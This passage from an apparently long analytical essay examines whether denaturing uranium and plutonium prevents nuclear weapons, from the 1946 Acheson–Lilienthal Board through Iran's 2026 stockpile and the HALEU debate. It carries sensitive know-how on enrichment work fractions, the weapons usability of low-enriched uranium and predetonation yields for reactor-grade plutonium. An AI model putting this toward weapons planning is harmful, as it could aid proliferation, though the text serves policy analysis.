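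It was a little unfair to blame the public. Newspaper readers had formed their opinion from a government report that described denatured material as unusable in effective explosives, and the government withheld the figures. Baruch said the United States would share only what other delegations needed for a "reasonable understanding" of its proposals, and that anything further would depend on ratification of the treaty. Governments would therefore have had to accept the arrangement before they could fully examine it.

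### Why the United Nations talks never tested the claim

The Scientific and Technical Committee of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission was the obvious body to check the report's claims. But Wu writes that most of the committee's information came from the United States, chiefly through the Acheson–Lilienthal Report itself and the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project published in August 1945. The American government had cleared both for release. The Soviet member complained, correctly, that the information was "limited and incomplete", and he treated the committee's conclusions as hypothetical. The committee concluded only that nothing in the available facts suggested that effective control was technically impossible.

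The commission was similarly cautious about denaturing. Its first report, in December 1946, and its second, in September 1947, allowed for national use of denatured materials only if denaturing proved technically feasible. The Board had stated as fact that denaturing was feasible, but within nine months of its report, the majority that broadly supported the American plan had made feasibility a condition still to be met.

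Denaturing never became a major issue in the negotiations. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* attributes this partly to the general scepticism and partly to Soviet opposition to international ownership and inspection. Both explanations are plausible, but the second probably counted for more, because a government that rejected the Authority had no reason to argue about the quality of the fuel the Authority would lease. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said in July 1946 that his government could not accept the American proposals either as a whole or in their separate parts. According to the United Nations text, the Soviet delegate did not take part in discussing the draft of the December report.

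As a result, none of the negotiators had much motive to press the question. A country that seriously planned to run its power stations on leased fuel, or whose neighbor did, would have wanted to know how much plutonium-240 the fuel contained and what sort of bomb it would make. The talks broke down long before any country reached that stage.

### Whether the experts were wrong or the public misunderstood them

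The public expected too much of denaturing. The Board had told readers that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, and it had combined denaturing with licences, leases and visits. It never claimed that denaturing alone would keep the peace. When *Time* wrote of harmless materials distributed freely, it left out most of these precautions. The scientists' statement in April was a reasonable attempt to restate them.

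But this explanation does not cover plutonium. The Board had warned about inventions that might come later, while the April concession was about what people could already do. Nothing in the statement suggests a discovery in the three and a half weeks between the two. Four of the twelve signatories had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, including Oppenheimer, the Board's only physicist. They almost certainly knew as much about weakened plutonium bombs on 16 March as they did on 9 April.

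Oppenheimer and his colleagues may well have meant the word "effective" to exclude a bomb with a tenth of its intended power. In 1946 they were thinking of war between great powers, and they doubted that a handful of poor and unpredictable bombs would decide one. But a government deciding whether to let its neighbour run a plutonium reactor would have wanted to know that such bombs were possible, and it could not have learned this from the Board's wording.

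The Board's hedges about uranium were about right, but its description of plutonium was mistaken, or at best seriously misleading, and an enthusiastic press then spread it. Oppenheimer seems to have come to a similar view. Herken calls denaturing perhaps the weakest element of the plan and writes in Brotherhood of the Bomb that Oppenheimer later acknowledged this.

In *The Baruch Plan* (1972), Wu instead concluded that the American position on denaturing appeared to rest on a "technology forecast", a principle that nobody had yet demonstrated in practice 25 years later. She saw this as a case where scientific advisers' forecasts would not have met diplomats' needs.

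"Forecast" fits what the Board said about future bomb designs. It fits less well with what the Board said about existing designs, which people at Los Alamos could have helped to check at the time. Wu also treated denaturing as a single principle, as the Board had, although the evidence for uranium differed from the evidence for plutonium. By 1972 most American power reactors ran on uranium with only a few per cent of uranium-235, far too dilute for a bomb. The utilities had chosen that fuel because it suited their reactors, but in using it they had shown that diluted uranium could generate power on a large scale. For plutonium, "undemonstrated" understated the problem with denaturing.

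## Uranium: dilution that delays a bomb but can be undone

The Board of Consultants was right about the physics of uranium. Diluted uranium cannot be made into a practical bomb until an enrichment plant separates the isotopes again. Dilution therefore protects other countries only for as long as a government needs to build and run such a plant, which takes far less time and effort than it did in 1946.

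### What uranium-238 does to a chain reaction

Fission releases fast neutrons. A neutron of any speed can split uranium-235, but only a fast one has much chance of splitting uranium-238. A neutron that bounces off a uranium-238 nucleus usually becomes too slow to have much chance of splitting another, though one may still absorb it.

Adding uranium-238 therefore lowers k. A larger piece of metal partly compensates, because a smaller proportion of the neutrons escape through its surface. But the reaction still grows more slowly, and the metal flies apart before much of it has split. A reactor avoids this problem by slowing its neutrons.

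Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Science* that ordinary power-reactor fuel, with 3 to 5% uranium-235, cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium above about 6% can, but just above that level a weapon would need an impossibly large mass. The mass needed shrinks as the percentage rises, with no sharp point at which it becomes practical. Any legal limit is therefore a judgment about how large and awkward a weapon a government would accept.

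### Easy to mix, slow to separate

Diluting uranium takes ordinary chemical engineering. A plant can blend the two isotopes as gases, liquids or molten metal. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% contains 900 grams of uranium-235, so adding 3.5 kilograms of uranium-238 brings it down to 20%, and adding 17 kilograms brings it down to 5%. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons programme this way and sold it to the United States as power-station fuel. That is the most successful use of denaturing so far, although Russia kept enrichment plants that could have reversed the dilution.

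Reversing the dilution requires an enrichment plant, and the Manhattan Project scientists' estimate of one to three years was the time needed to build and run one. Nothing in the diluted uranium limits how quickly someone can enrich it again, so every improvement in enrichment technology shortens the delay.

### How 20% became the line

Modern rules put the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20%. Kemp and colleagues trace the figure to 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw American nuclear work, concluded from Los Alamos studies that uranium enriched below 10% was of no use in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium between 10 and 20% had "weapon significance" if a country had enough of it. The commission allowed exports up to 20% anyway, partly because reactors using less enriched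 fuel would cost more, but it kept each shipment below the amount that would be significant for weapons.

The original rule thus limited both percentage and quantity, but American regulators later dropped the limit on quantity from their security rules. After a new study in the mid-1960s, the commission exempted any amount of uranium below 20%, and in 1979 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted 20% as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium. Kemp and colleagues could not establish why, because the details are still classified. They suggest that regulators saw little danger in research reactors, which held small amounts, and that the industry panel behind the commission's approach expected uranium to be scarce and reactors to run on plutonium, a much better bomb material. J. Carson Mark, who had led the weapons theory division at Los Alamos, told Congress in 1984 that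 uranium enriched to as little as 10% could be used in weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same 20% threshold to decide how often to check. It classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as "direct-use" material, meaning that a government could put it in a weapon without enriching it further. The agency aims to detect the diversion of fresh direct-use material within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium. The difference reflects how much warning the agency expects to have, on the assumption that a government would still need a long time to make a weapon from low-enriched uranium.

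The conversion of research reactors has tested the Board's other claim, that denatured fuel works with "no essential loss" of effectiveness. Many of these reactors ran on uranium enriched to about 93%, and in 1978 the United States began a programme to convert them to fuel enriched to just under 20%. A core of the same size then needs nearly five times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235, plus a little more to make up for the neutrons that uranium-238 absorbs. Engineers had to develop much denser fuels before most operators could switch. More than a hundred reactors and isotope plants worldwide have since converted or shut down. The most powerful research reactors have been the hardest to convert, because they need the most neutrons from the smallest core. The Board was roughly right, but making up for the loss has taken decades of work on fuel design.

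### The limit for uranium-233

Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium, can also be diluted with uranium-238. It sustains a chain reaction more readily than uranium-235, so it needs more dilution. In 1998, engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed a limit of about 12% uranium-233, because they calculated that this mixture would be as hard to use in a weapon as one with 20% uranium-235.

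Because the 12% figure for uranium-233 is based on the 20% figure for uranium-235, it is too high if the 20% figure is. Uranium-233 is also somewhat easier than uranium-235 to separate from uranium-238, because the difference in mass is larger (five units instead of three). It usually contains traces of uranium-232, whose decay products emit penetrating gamma rays. These make the material dangerous to handle and easier to detect, but do not prevent an explosion.

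### Why most of the work comes early

Crossing the 20% line sounds like the start of a weapons effort. Measured by the work involved, it is close to the end.

Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to 20% has four. Enriching to 20% therefore removes about 136 of the original 140, and reaching 90% means removing most of the remaining four.

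Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Suppose a plant divides *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, and let *x* stand for the share of uranium-235 in each. The work is

*P*·*V*(*x*ₚ) + *W*·*V*(*x*𝓌) − *F*·*V*(*x*𝒻), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)].

*V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches purity in either one, so separating a mixture into two less mixed parts counts as work in the formula. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, the work needed for a given amount of uranium-235 is divided as follows.

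| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom | Work done towards 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | None |
| 5% | 19 | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 89% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 97% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100% |

Enriching uranium even to 5%, the upper end of the range for ordinary power-station fuel, takes two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapon grade. A country with a stock just below 20% is still within the permitted limit, with about nine-tenths of the work done. Diluting weapon-grade uranium to 20% therefore undoes only about a tenth of the work that went into it, while diluting it to 5% undoes a third.

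The delay also depends on how much enrichment capacity a government has. A plant that makes fuel for several large power stations could do the remaining tenth of the separative work very quickly. This is why the 1946 scientists gave a separate estimate of some months for a country that already had separation plants.

### From Oak Ridge to the centrifuge

The Board pictured enrichment as a huge industrial undertaking because it was one in 1946. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), compares the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge with later centrifuge plants. The Oak Ridge plant employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could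 build a centrifuge plant capable of supplying a small weapons programme. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp put the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each pass separates the isotopes far better than a pass through the porous barrier of a diffusion plant, so a centrifuge plant needs dozens of stages in sequence instead of thousands and uses roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same enrichment.

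The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges before dropping them in favour of diffusion, so the Board had reason to foresee something of the kind, and to some extent it did. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described the Oak Ridge plants as huge and power-hungry and wrongly judged that they would "quite probably" always be so, but added that this was "not a law of nature." It therefore argued, sensibly, that the Atomic Development Authority had to do its own research so that it would be the first to know of a better method.

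Smaller plants weaken denaturing because they take less time to build and are harder to find. Other governments could hardly have overlooked a factory that used more power than a large city, but a centrifuge hall looks like a workshop. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that a secret programme would be extremely difficult to detect. The evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British studies. Kemp told MIT News that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme at all remained hard, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at it.

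The record on secrecy is more mixed than Kemp's conclusion suggests. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French leaders exposed a second, at Fordow, in 2009, both before production had begun. But nobody knows how many plants stayed hidden. Kemp also points out that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb, and argues that governments should worry more about why a country would want one. That advice conflicts with the idea behind denaturing, which was supposed to provide safety whatever a government wanted.

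### Iran's stockpile in late 2026

Iran shows how short the delay can become. In 2015 it agreed with six world powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep only a small stock of it. American officials said this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its limits. In July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the time at one or two weeks. These estimates cover only the enrichment, and building a weapon would take longer.

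Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that reaching this level takes more than 90% of the work needed for weapon-grade uranium, and notes that better centrifuges would make a secret site smaller and easier to hide. In an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Goldston calculated that Iran had spent about 55,330 SWU on its whole stock of 60% uranium and would need only 564 more, about 1%, to take it to 90%. The table above implies slightly more, because it assumes that the plant recovers nearly all the uranium-235.

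In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, destroying or badly damaging those at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% dates from 13 June, the day the bombing began. Sixteen months later, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency still could not establish the size, composition or location of the remaining stockpile.

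Diplomats have turned to denaturing as one way to resolve the dispute over Iran's enriched uranium. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum under which Iran would, at a minimum, dilute the uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Dilution appeals to Iran because the uranium can stay in the country. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated in November that it would not go abroad.

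The further uranium is diluted, the more work it takes to enrich it to weapon grade. By the formula above, diluting 60% uranium to just under 20% would multiply the remaining work by about four, and diluting it to 5%, the level of power-station fuel, would multiply it by about thirteen. Both levels count as "low-enriched", so a negotiator who asks only for that could get less than a third of the protection that power-station fuel would give.

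Neither figure means much unless outsiders know what centrifuges Iran still has. The IAEA told its members on 13 November that it did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started. Iran has not let them return to any of the sites bombed in that campaign.

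On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the agency's board that inspectors had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had argued that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats of attack ended. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026) reports both positions. Iran's mission in Vienna also objected that it had no assurance its information would not be used to choose targets. This is a real difficulty for any inspection system, but the other governments still lack the information they need about the uranium. By 21 November, the talks with the United States had stalled over the stockpile, according to *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (Webindia123, 2026).

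Inspectors in Iran therefore cannot give the assurance about separation plants that the scientists asked for in April 1946, or verify the material that Iran would have to dilute.

### The dispute over fuel just below 20%

Reactor companies have also raised doubts about the old 20% limit by planning to use fuel just below it. Many new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which the industry defines as uranium enriched to between 5 and 20% uranium-235. Very small reactors lose so many neutrons that they cannot start without it, and most designers prefer 19.75%, as close to the limit as they can get. *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* (Maize) reports that TerraPower's planned Natrium reactor would use fuel averaging 18.5% and that Oklo's Aurora would use 19.75%.

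R. Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin (who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb) and Frank von Hippel argued in *Science* in June 2024 that this fuel is not safely denatured. Using a formula from the wartime project and unclassified data, they concluded that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon without further enrichment, and that a single reactor might hold enough of it. In 1954 the 20% line came with a limit on quantity that would have covered this case, but the modern rules no longer include that limit.

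"The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium" recommended keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12% enrichment, or else guarding larger amounts of more highly enriched fuel as strictly as weapons-usable uranium. Current security standards for HALEU aim at most to detect a theft early, while the strictest standards aim to prevent one. The paper also called for a new study by the American weapons laboratories, with independent review. It warned that if HALEU became a standard fuel without such restrictions, countries that held it would be "only days away from a bomb" and others would have no warning.

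The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, answered the article in an open letter in September, saying it saw no new information that justified a change. It noted that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that inspections and accounting already covered the material. The society thought the article understated how hard it is to turn reactor fuel into a weapon, which it considered impossible for some fuels. It also objected to the United States changing an international standard alone, and to the proposed study, because the article had already stated what the study would conclude.

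Some of the society's criticism is fair. "Days" makes sense only for a government that has prepared everything else in advance, and the article offers no separate evidence for it. Fuel form also matters, because some reactors use tiny coated particles from which the uranium is hard to extract. But the society misread the central claim when it wrote that the definition of weapons-usable rested solely on having a finite critical mass. Kemp and colleagues wrote that uranium has a finite critical mass above about 6% enrichment, but they put the practical limit for weapons at twice that. The society offered no competing figure and deferred to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons. The record of research reactors is also weak evidence, since each held little fuel. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel made this reply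 in *Science* in January 2025, adding that the United States had set the first HALEU standards by doing its own studies early and could do so again.

That month Jill Hruby, the head of the NNSA, accepted that the question needed work. She wrote in a letter to *Science* that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, and noted that risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel (NNSA, 2025). She did not endorse a lower limit. The agency's existing assessments are largely classified, so outsiders again have to judge a denaturing claim without the best evidence. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, still maintained that no one had adequately considered what widespread use of the fuel would mean for terrorism and proliferation.

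Production of HALEU has gone ahead during the argument. According to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the agency is diluting highly enriched uranium left over from defence needs into HALEU for industry. This eliminates weapons material under the 20% rule, but the dilution stops too soon under the limit that Kemp and colleagues propose. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, noted in August 2026 that federal law also directs the Department of Energy to support advanced reactors and the supply of this fuel. The department is therefore helping to create a market for HALEU while overseeing the agency assessing its risks, which is why Kemp and colleagues wanted outside reviewers for the study.

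## Plutonium: why adding other isotopes does not prevent a bomb

A government must enrich diluted uranium again before it can make a practical bomb, but it can use plutonium mixed with plutonium-240 as it is, if it accepts a weaker, less predictable bomb that is harder to build and store.

### How stray neutrons weaken a bomb

The Board started from a real effect, predetonation, which had ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb in 1944. Plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons, and if one starts the chain reaction before the implosion is complete, less of the plutonium splits before the bomb blows itself apart.

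The more plutonium-240 there is, the more likely the bomb is to go off early and release less energy than its designers intended. Nobody can predict how much less, because that depends on when the first neutron happens to arrive. With enough plutonium-240, nearly every bomb would go off early, so a general could not count on any of them to release the intended energy.

All of this is correct, but it does not make the mixture safe, because predetonation can reduce a bomb's yield only so far. The chain reaction cannot start until the plutonium is dense enough to sustain it, and the plutonium continues to be compressed during the short time the reaction takes to grow. Weapon designers call the minimum yield the fizzle yield, but an explosion of that size could still destroy the middle of a city.

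### The estimates of July 1945

Los Alamos tested the implosion bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. A week later Oppenheimer wrote to General Groves's deputy with estimates of how the same design would perform in combat. He put the chance of a less than optimal explosion at about 12%, the chance of a yield under 5,000 tons of TNT at about 6%, and the chance of one under 1,000 tons at about 2% (quoted in Mark, von Hippel and Lyman, *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, 1993).

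Oppenheimer added that the yield should not be much less than 1,000 tons unless some component actually malfunctioned. This is the most important sentence in the letter for denaturing, because the fizzle yield hardly depends on how many neutrons the plutonium emits, although the percentages do. Oppenheimer did not give a figure for the fizzle yield, but Mark and colleagues infer that he had about 700 tons in mind.

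Groves passed the warning on to the Army's Chief of Staff in a memorandum, *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* (Groves, 1945). He blamed an "undesirable isotope" that built up as the Hanford reactors raised their output. Censors removed his percentages from one released copy, but Mark and colleagues give them as 12%, rising to 20%. Groves still expected an explosion "on the order of thousands of tons".

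In the same memorandum he forecast at least five bombs in November and seven in December. He was in charge of making the bombs, and he regarded plutonium-240 as a tolerable problem. He knew that the plutonium would get worse as production increased, but he planned to increase production anyway.

Neither he nor Oppenheimer was writing about denatured plutonium. The Hanford reactors had been running for only a few months, so their plutonium contained very little plutonium-240, and anyone who wanted to denature it would have added far more. The letter did not settle the question that the Board faced eight months later, but it contained the numbers for a rough answer. Outsiders could not work out that answer, because the two documents played no part in public debate until they resurfaced in 1976.

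### Ten times as many neutrons

The sum is short. Suppose that a batch of plutonium emits ten times as many stray neutrons as the plutonium of 1945, and that the bomb is otherwise the same. The batch then behaves like ten independent sources, each with an 88% chance of not setting the bomb off early. The bomb reaches its full yield only if none of the ten does so, and the chance of that is

0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28.

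By the same rule, the chance of a yield above 5,000 tons falls from 94% to 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%, and the chance of one above 1,000 tons falls from 98% to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Mark and colleagues publish these results, which divide the possible outcomes as follows.

| Yield (tons of TNT) | Plutonium of July 1945 | Ten times the neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Full, about 20,000 | 88% | 28% |
| 5,000 up to full | 6% | 26% |
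| 1,000 to 5,000 | 4% | 28% |
| Fizzle yield to 1,000 | 2% | 18% |

An officer who needs 20,000 tons every time would reject the second bomb, since it falls short nearly three times out of four. A neighbouring government would see from the same column that the bomb has more than four chances in five of exploding with a yield above 1,000 tons. The Board's word "effective" addresses only the officer's question, which is whether the bomb reliably yields 20,000 tons.

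By the same rule, the rise from 12% to 20% that Groves expected would mean about 75% more neutrons, a rough measure of how quickly he thought the plutonium would deteriorate.

Mark and colleagues use Oppenheimer's rough percentages only to show the general pattern, and expect that modern data would change them. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel can emit even more neutrons than in the tenfold case, which further lowers the chances of the larger yields but leaves the fizzle yield about the same.

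The National Academy of Sciences calculated in *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994) that a 1,000-ton bomb would destroy things out to roughly a third of the distance that the Hiroshima bomb did, although its yield is only about a fifteenth as large. Blast spreads through a volume, so its reach shrinks much more slowly than the yield. For comparison, a munitions ship that blew up in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917 had a force of nearly 3,000 tons and killed about 1,800 people. A 1,000-ton nuclear explosion would also give off intense radiation, which the ship did not.

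Twelve scientists conceded on 9 April 1946 that denaturing might only reduce a weapon's effectiveness by a "large factor", but they never said how large. A drop in yield from 20,000 tons to 1,000, a factor of 20, would fit their words.

### Why plutonium-240 does not dilute a bomb

The comparison with uranium may also have misled the Board. Adding enough uranium-238 makes an explosive chain reaction impossible, because it absorbs neutrons that would otherwise split uranium-235.

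Plutonium-240 does much less of this. Slow neutrons rarely split it, but the fast neutrons in a bomb often do, far more readily than they split uranium-238. Plutonium-240 therefore contributes to the explosion it is supposed to prevent. Mark and colleagues point out that plutonium metal can sustain a chain reaction whatever its mixture of isotopes. This means there is no safe limit for plutonium-240 like the one for uranium, which regulators can argue should be 20% or 12%.

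In an ordinary reactor, which runs on slow neutrons, plutonium-240 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Each absorption produces plutonium-241, which is a good fuel, but uses up a neutron. The Board wanted a substance that would hinder a bomb but not a reactor. Purely as a diluent, plutonium-240 comes closer to doing the opposite. Its only real effect against a bomb comes from the neutrons it emits, and these cannot reduce the explosion below the fizzle yield.

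Plutonium-238 is the one isotope that would prevent a bomb, because it decays so fast that it heats itself strongly. The Department of Energy concluded in *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) that every mixture of plutonium isotopes is usable in a bomb except nearly pure plutonium-238. International inspectors do not have to monitor plutonium that contains more than 80% plutonium-238. But plutonium from power reactors contains only 1 or 2%, and governments make plutonium-238 by the kilogram, mainly to power spacecraft. That is too little to denature the fuel of a power industry, and reactor operators would not want it in their fuel anyway.

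### The test of 1962

In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb of roughly the kind that the Board thought ineffective. The device, fired underground at its Nevada test site, contained reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapon-grade plutonium, which has no more than 7% plutonium-240. In July 1977 the government declassified the fact that it had used reactor-grade plutonium. In 1994 the Department of Energy added, in *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, that the test was successful, that the yield was less than 20,000 tons of TNT, and that the plutonium came from Britain under a 1958 defence agreement. The department withheld the exact yield, the amount of plutonium and its isotopic composition because it thought they might help countries that wanted a bomb.

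This should have ended the argument, but much of the debate since has been about the test itself, because the meaning of "reactor-grade" has changed. In 1962 American officials used the term for any plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240. In the 1970s they began calling 7 to 19% "fuel-grade" and kept "reactor-grade" for 19% and above. According to Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used ...?*, the department mentioned the change in 1994 without saying which definition it was using.

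Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in 2002 that the plutonium contained only 12% plutonium-240, citing an unnamed source. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, has given a composition that implies 13 or 14%. Australia's safeguards office first put the plutonium near the weapon-grade end of the fuel-grade range, but by 2006 it thought 14 to 18% was likely.

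Jones thinks the plutonium-240 content was 20 to 23%, and has the best evidence, most of it about what plutonium was available at the time. In October 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Hanford to make a batch with 20% plutonium-240. Hanford had to leave uranium in the reactor much longer than usual, and the fuel kept rupturing. It gave up in September 1959, after reaching only 15%. Britain, meanwhile, was using its military reactors to test fuel for its future power stations. By mid-1962 some of that fuel had been in the reactors long enough to yield plutonium in the range Jones proposes. Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos theorist, said in 1993 that the test used the highest plutonium-240 content available. The United States already had plutonium at 15%, so it is unlikely to have sought 12% plutonium from Britain.

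This inference depends on Mark's memory after three decades and on a test date that remains secret. Jones counts 36 tests that fit the published description, the first on 30 January 1962 and the last on 14 December. His British figures are for the middle of the year. If the test took place in the winter, the best fuel then available may have contained less plutonium-240.

Alexander DeVolpi, a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory, distrusts the whole account. In the newsletter Physics and Society (2015), he complained that the department had published exact yields for many other tests but only an upper limit for this one. He suspected that officials had overstated either the grade of the plutonium or the success of the test. His complaint about secrecy is reasonable, since "less than 20,000 tons" could describe either a very weak explosion or a strong one.

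DeVolpi's other example weakens his argument. He writes that Britain tested reactor-grade plutonium in Australia in 1953, was dissatisfied, and never put it in its weapons. But he also gives the composition as 87 to 91% plutonium-239, which is fuel-grade by the modern American definition. He cannot fairly use a loose meaning of "reactor-grade" for the British test and a strict one for the American test. By his own account, the British devices also exploded with a force equal to 8,000 to 10,000 tons of TNT.

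The grade of the plutonium used in the 1962 test would matter a great deal if that test were the only evidence, because plutonium from today's power reactors is less suited to weapons than any grade that Jones or his opponents propose for the test. Jones puts the reactor plutonium at the equivalent of more than 30% plutonium-240 and accepts that nobody has tested it in a weapon. But the Department of Energy wrote that it drew its conclusion from the whole American record of nuclear tests and from its ability to predict results, with the 1962 test as one part of the evidence. A test at 15% plutonium-240 could check those predictions about as well as one at 20%. The weakness in this argument is that outsiders cannot see the record or the predictions.

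### The findings of 1994 and 1997

By the early 1990s the United States and Russia had agreed to dismantle thousands of warheads and had to decide what to do with the plutonium. The uranium was easier, because Russia could dilute it and sell it as fuel. In 1994 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes" could make a nuclear weapon, though some were less convenient or efficient than others.

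The National Academy of Sciences considered a fairly simple bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. It found that even if the reaction began at the worst possible moment, the yield would be one or a few thousand tons, and no concentration of the troublesome isotopes would make it smaller. That is somewhat higher than the 700 tons that Mark and colleagues attribute to Oppenheimer, but either figure refutes the Board's claim. An outsider cannot trace the difference because the Academy cited a classified report from the Livermore weapons laboratory alongside Mark's published work.

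The Academy also looked at two problems that the Board had not raised. Reactor-grade plutonium produces more heat than weapon-grade plutonium, and as it ages it gives off more penetrating radiation. The Academy thought that a builder would have to account for both but that neither would prevent a bomb.

The Department of Energy reached the same conclusion in January 1997, partly in the same words, so the two findings are less independent than they look. The department gave more detail about what different builders could achieve. A country or group with technology no better than that used for the first nuclear weapons could count on a yield equivalent to one or a few thousand tons of TNT, and would probably get significantly more. The United States or Russia could make weapons generally comparable in reliability and yield to their existing ones.

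That last claim is much stronger than the others, and its only public support is the department's word. Marsh and Stanford (2006), also retired Argonne physicists, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had tested such a design. DeVolpi reports that Mark told him, "You can't design around predetonation." That remark is consistent with Mark's article, in which he treats early explosions as likely and examines how large they would be, but it is harder to reconcile with the department's confidence about modern weapons. But denaturing fails even if the department was wrong about modern weapons, because the modest claim about a simple bomb is enough.

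The department also acknowledged that every country that had built plutonium weapons had chosen to make weapon-grade plutonium for them. In the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant that would separate the isotopes of reactor-grade plutonium to bring it up to weapon grade. The Board was right that removing the denaturant would be a large industrial undertaking, but wrong to think that a government would have to remove it to build a bomb.

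Robert Selden, an American weapon designer, had put the official view more bluntly in 1976, calling the concept of denatured plutonium "fallacious" (quoted in Jones).

### Why governments have avoided it

DeVolpi, Marsh and Stanford think the official findings have frightened people unnecessarily. They point out that none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons is known to have put reactor-grade plutonium in its arsenal. Armed forces want weapons that have a predictable yield, can be stored safely and fit on a missile. DeVolpi sees the American plan for a separation plant as a sign of how little weapon designers wanted lower-grade plutonium. He also considers the phrase "weapons-usable" deliberately vague and would prefer officials to talk about what is weapon-grade.

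In 1994 the Department of Energy gave similar reasons for not using reactor-grade plutonium in American weapons. Because this plutonium is more radioactive, the government would have needed expensive plants with remote handling and would have had to worry about radiation exposure among people serving near the weapons. The department also cited American law, which forbids the military to use plutonium from commercial reactors. The absence of such plutonium from the American arsenal is therefore weaker evidence than DeVolpi takes it to be.

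Marsh and Stanford argue that any country prepared to pay for a serious weapons programme would find it simpler to make weapon-grade plutonium, as India did. They think a terrorist group would fail because it could not handle the heat or build the explosive assembly. In their view, the 1962 test avoided the heat problem and so could not show that reactor-grade plutonium was acceptable for weapons.

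Marsh and Stanford may well be right about terrorists, and the Department of Energy's confidence about small groups is difficult to check. But they do not defend denaturing. They write that reactor-grade plutonium can be made to explode, that inspectors must therefore watch it, and that an international organisation should oversee the plants that separate it from used fuel. This differs greatly from the Board's suggestion that nations could run power reactors on denatured plutonium with moderate supervision.

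DeVolpi comes closer to the Board's position. He cites G. Kessler, a retired scientist from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, who concluded that plutonium from the well-used fuel of today's most common power reactors would get too hot to make a bomb. If that were true, these reactors would denature their plutonium in normal operation. The Department of Energy had already found in 1997 that heat was not a significant hurdle, even for developing countries or smaller groups. In Kessler's favour, he published his analysis, while the department did not publish its own. But Mark, Selden and the department had access to the results of American tests, and none of them thought that heat or neutrons made the material safe.

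A simpler weakness of the argument from past choices is that the governments concerned had a better option. Jones points out that no country is known to have made a weapon from neptunium or from laser-enriched uranium, and that nobody doubts that either would work. The Department of Energy warned that a country or group might well turn to reactor-grade plutonium if it could not readily get enough weapon-grade plutonium.

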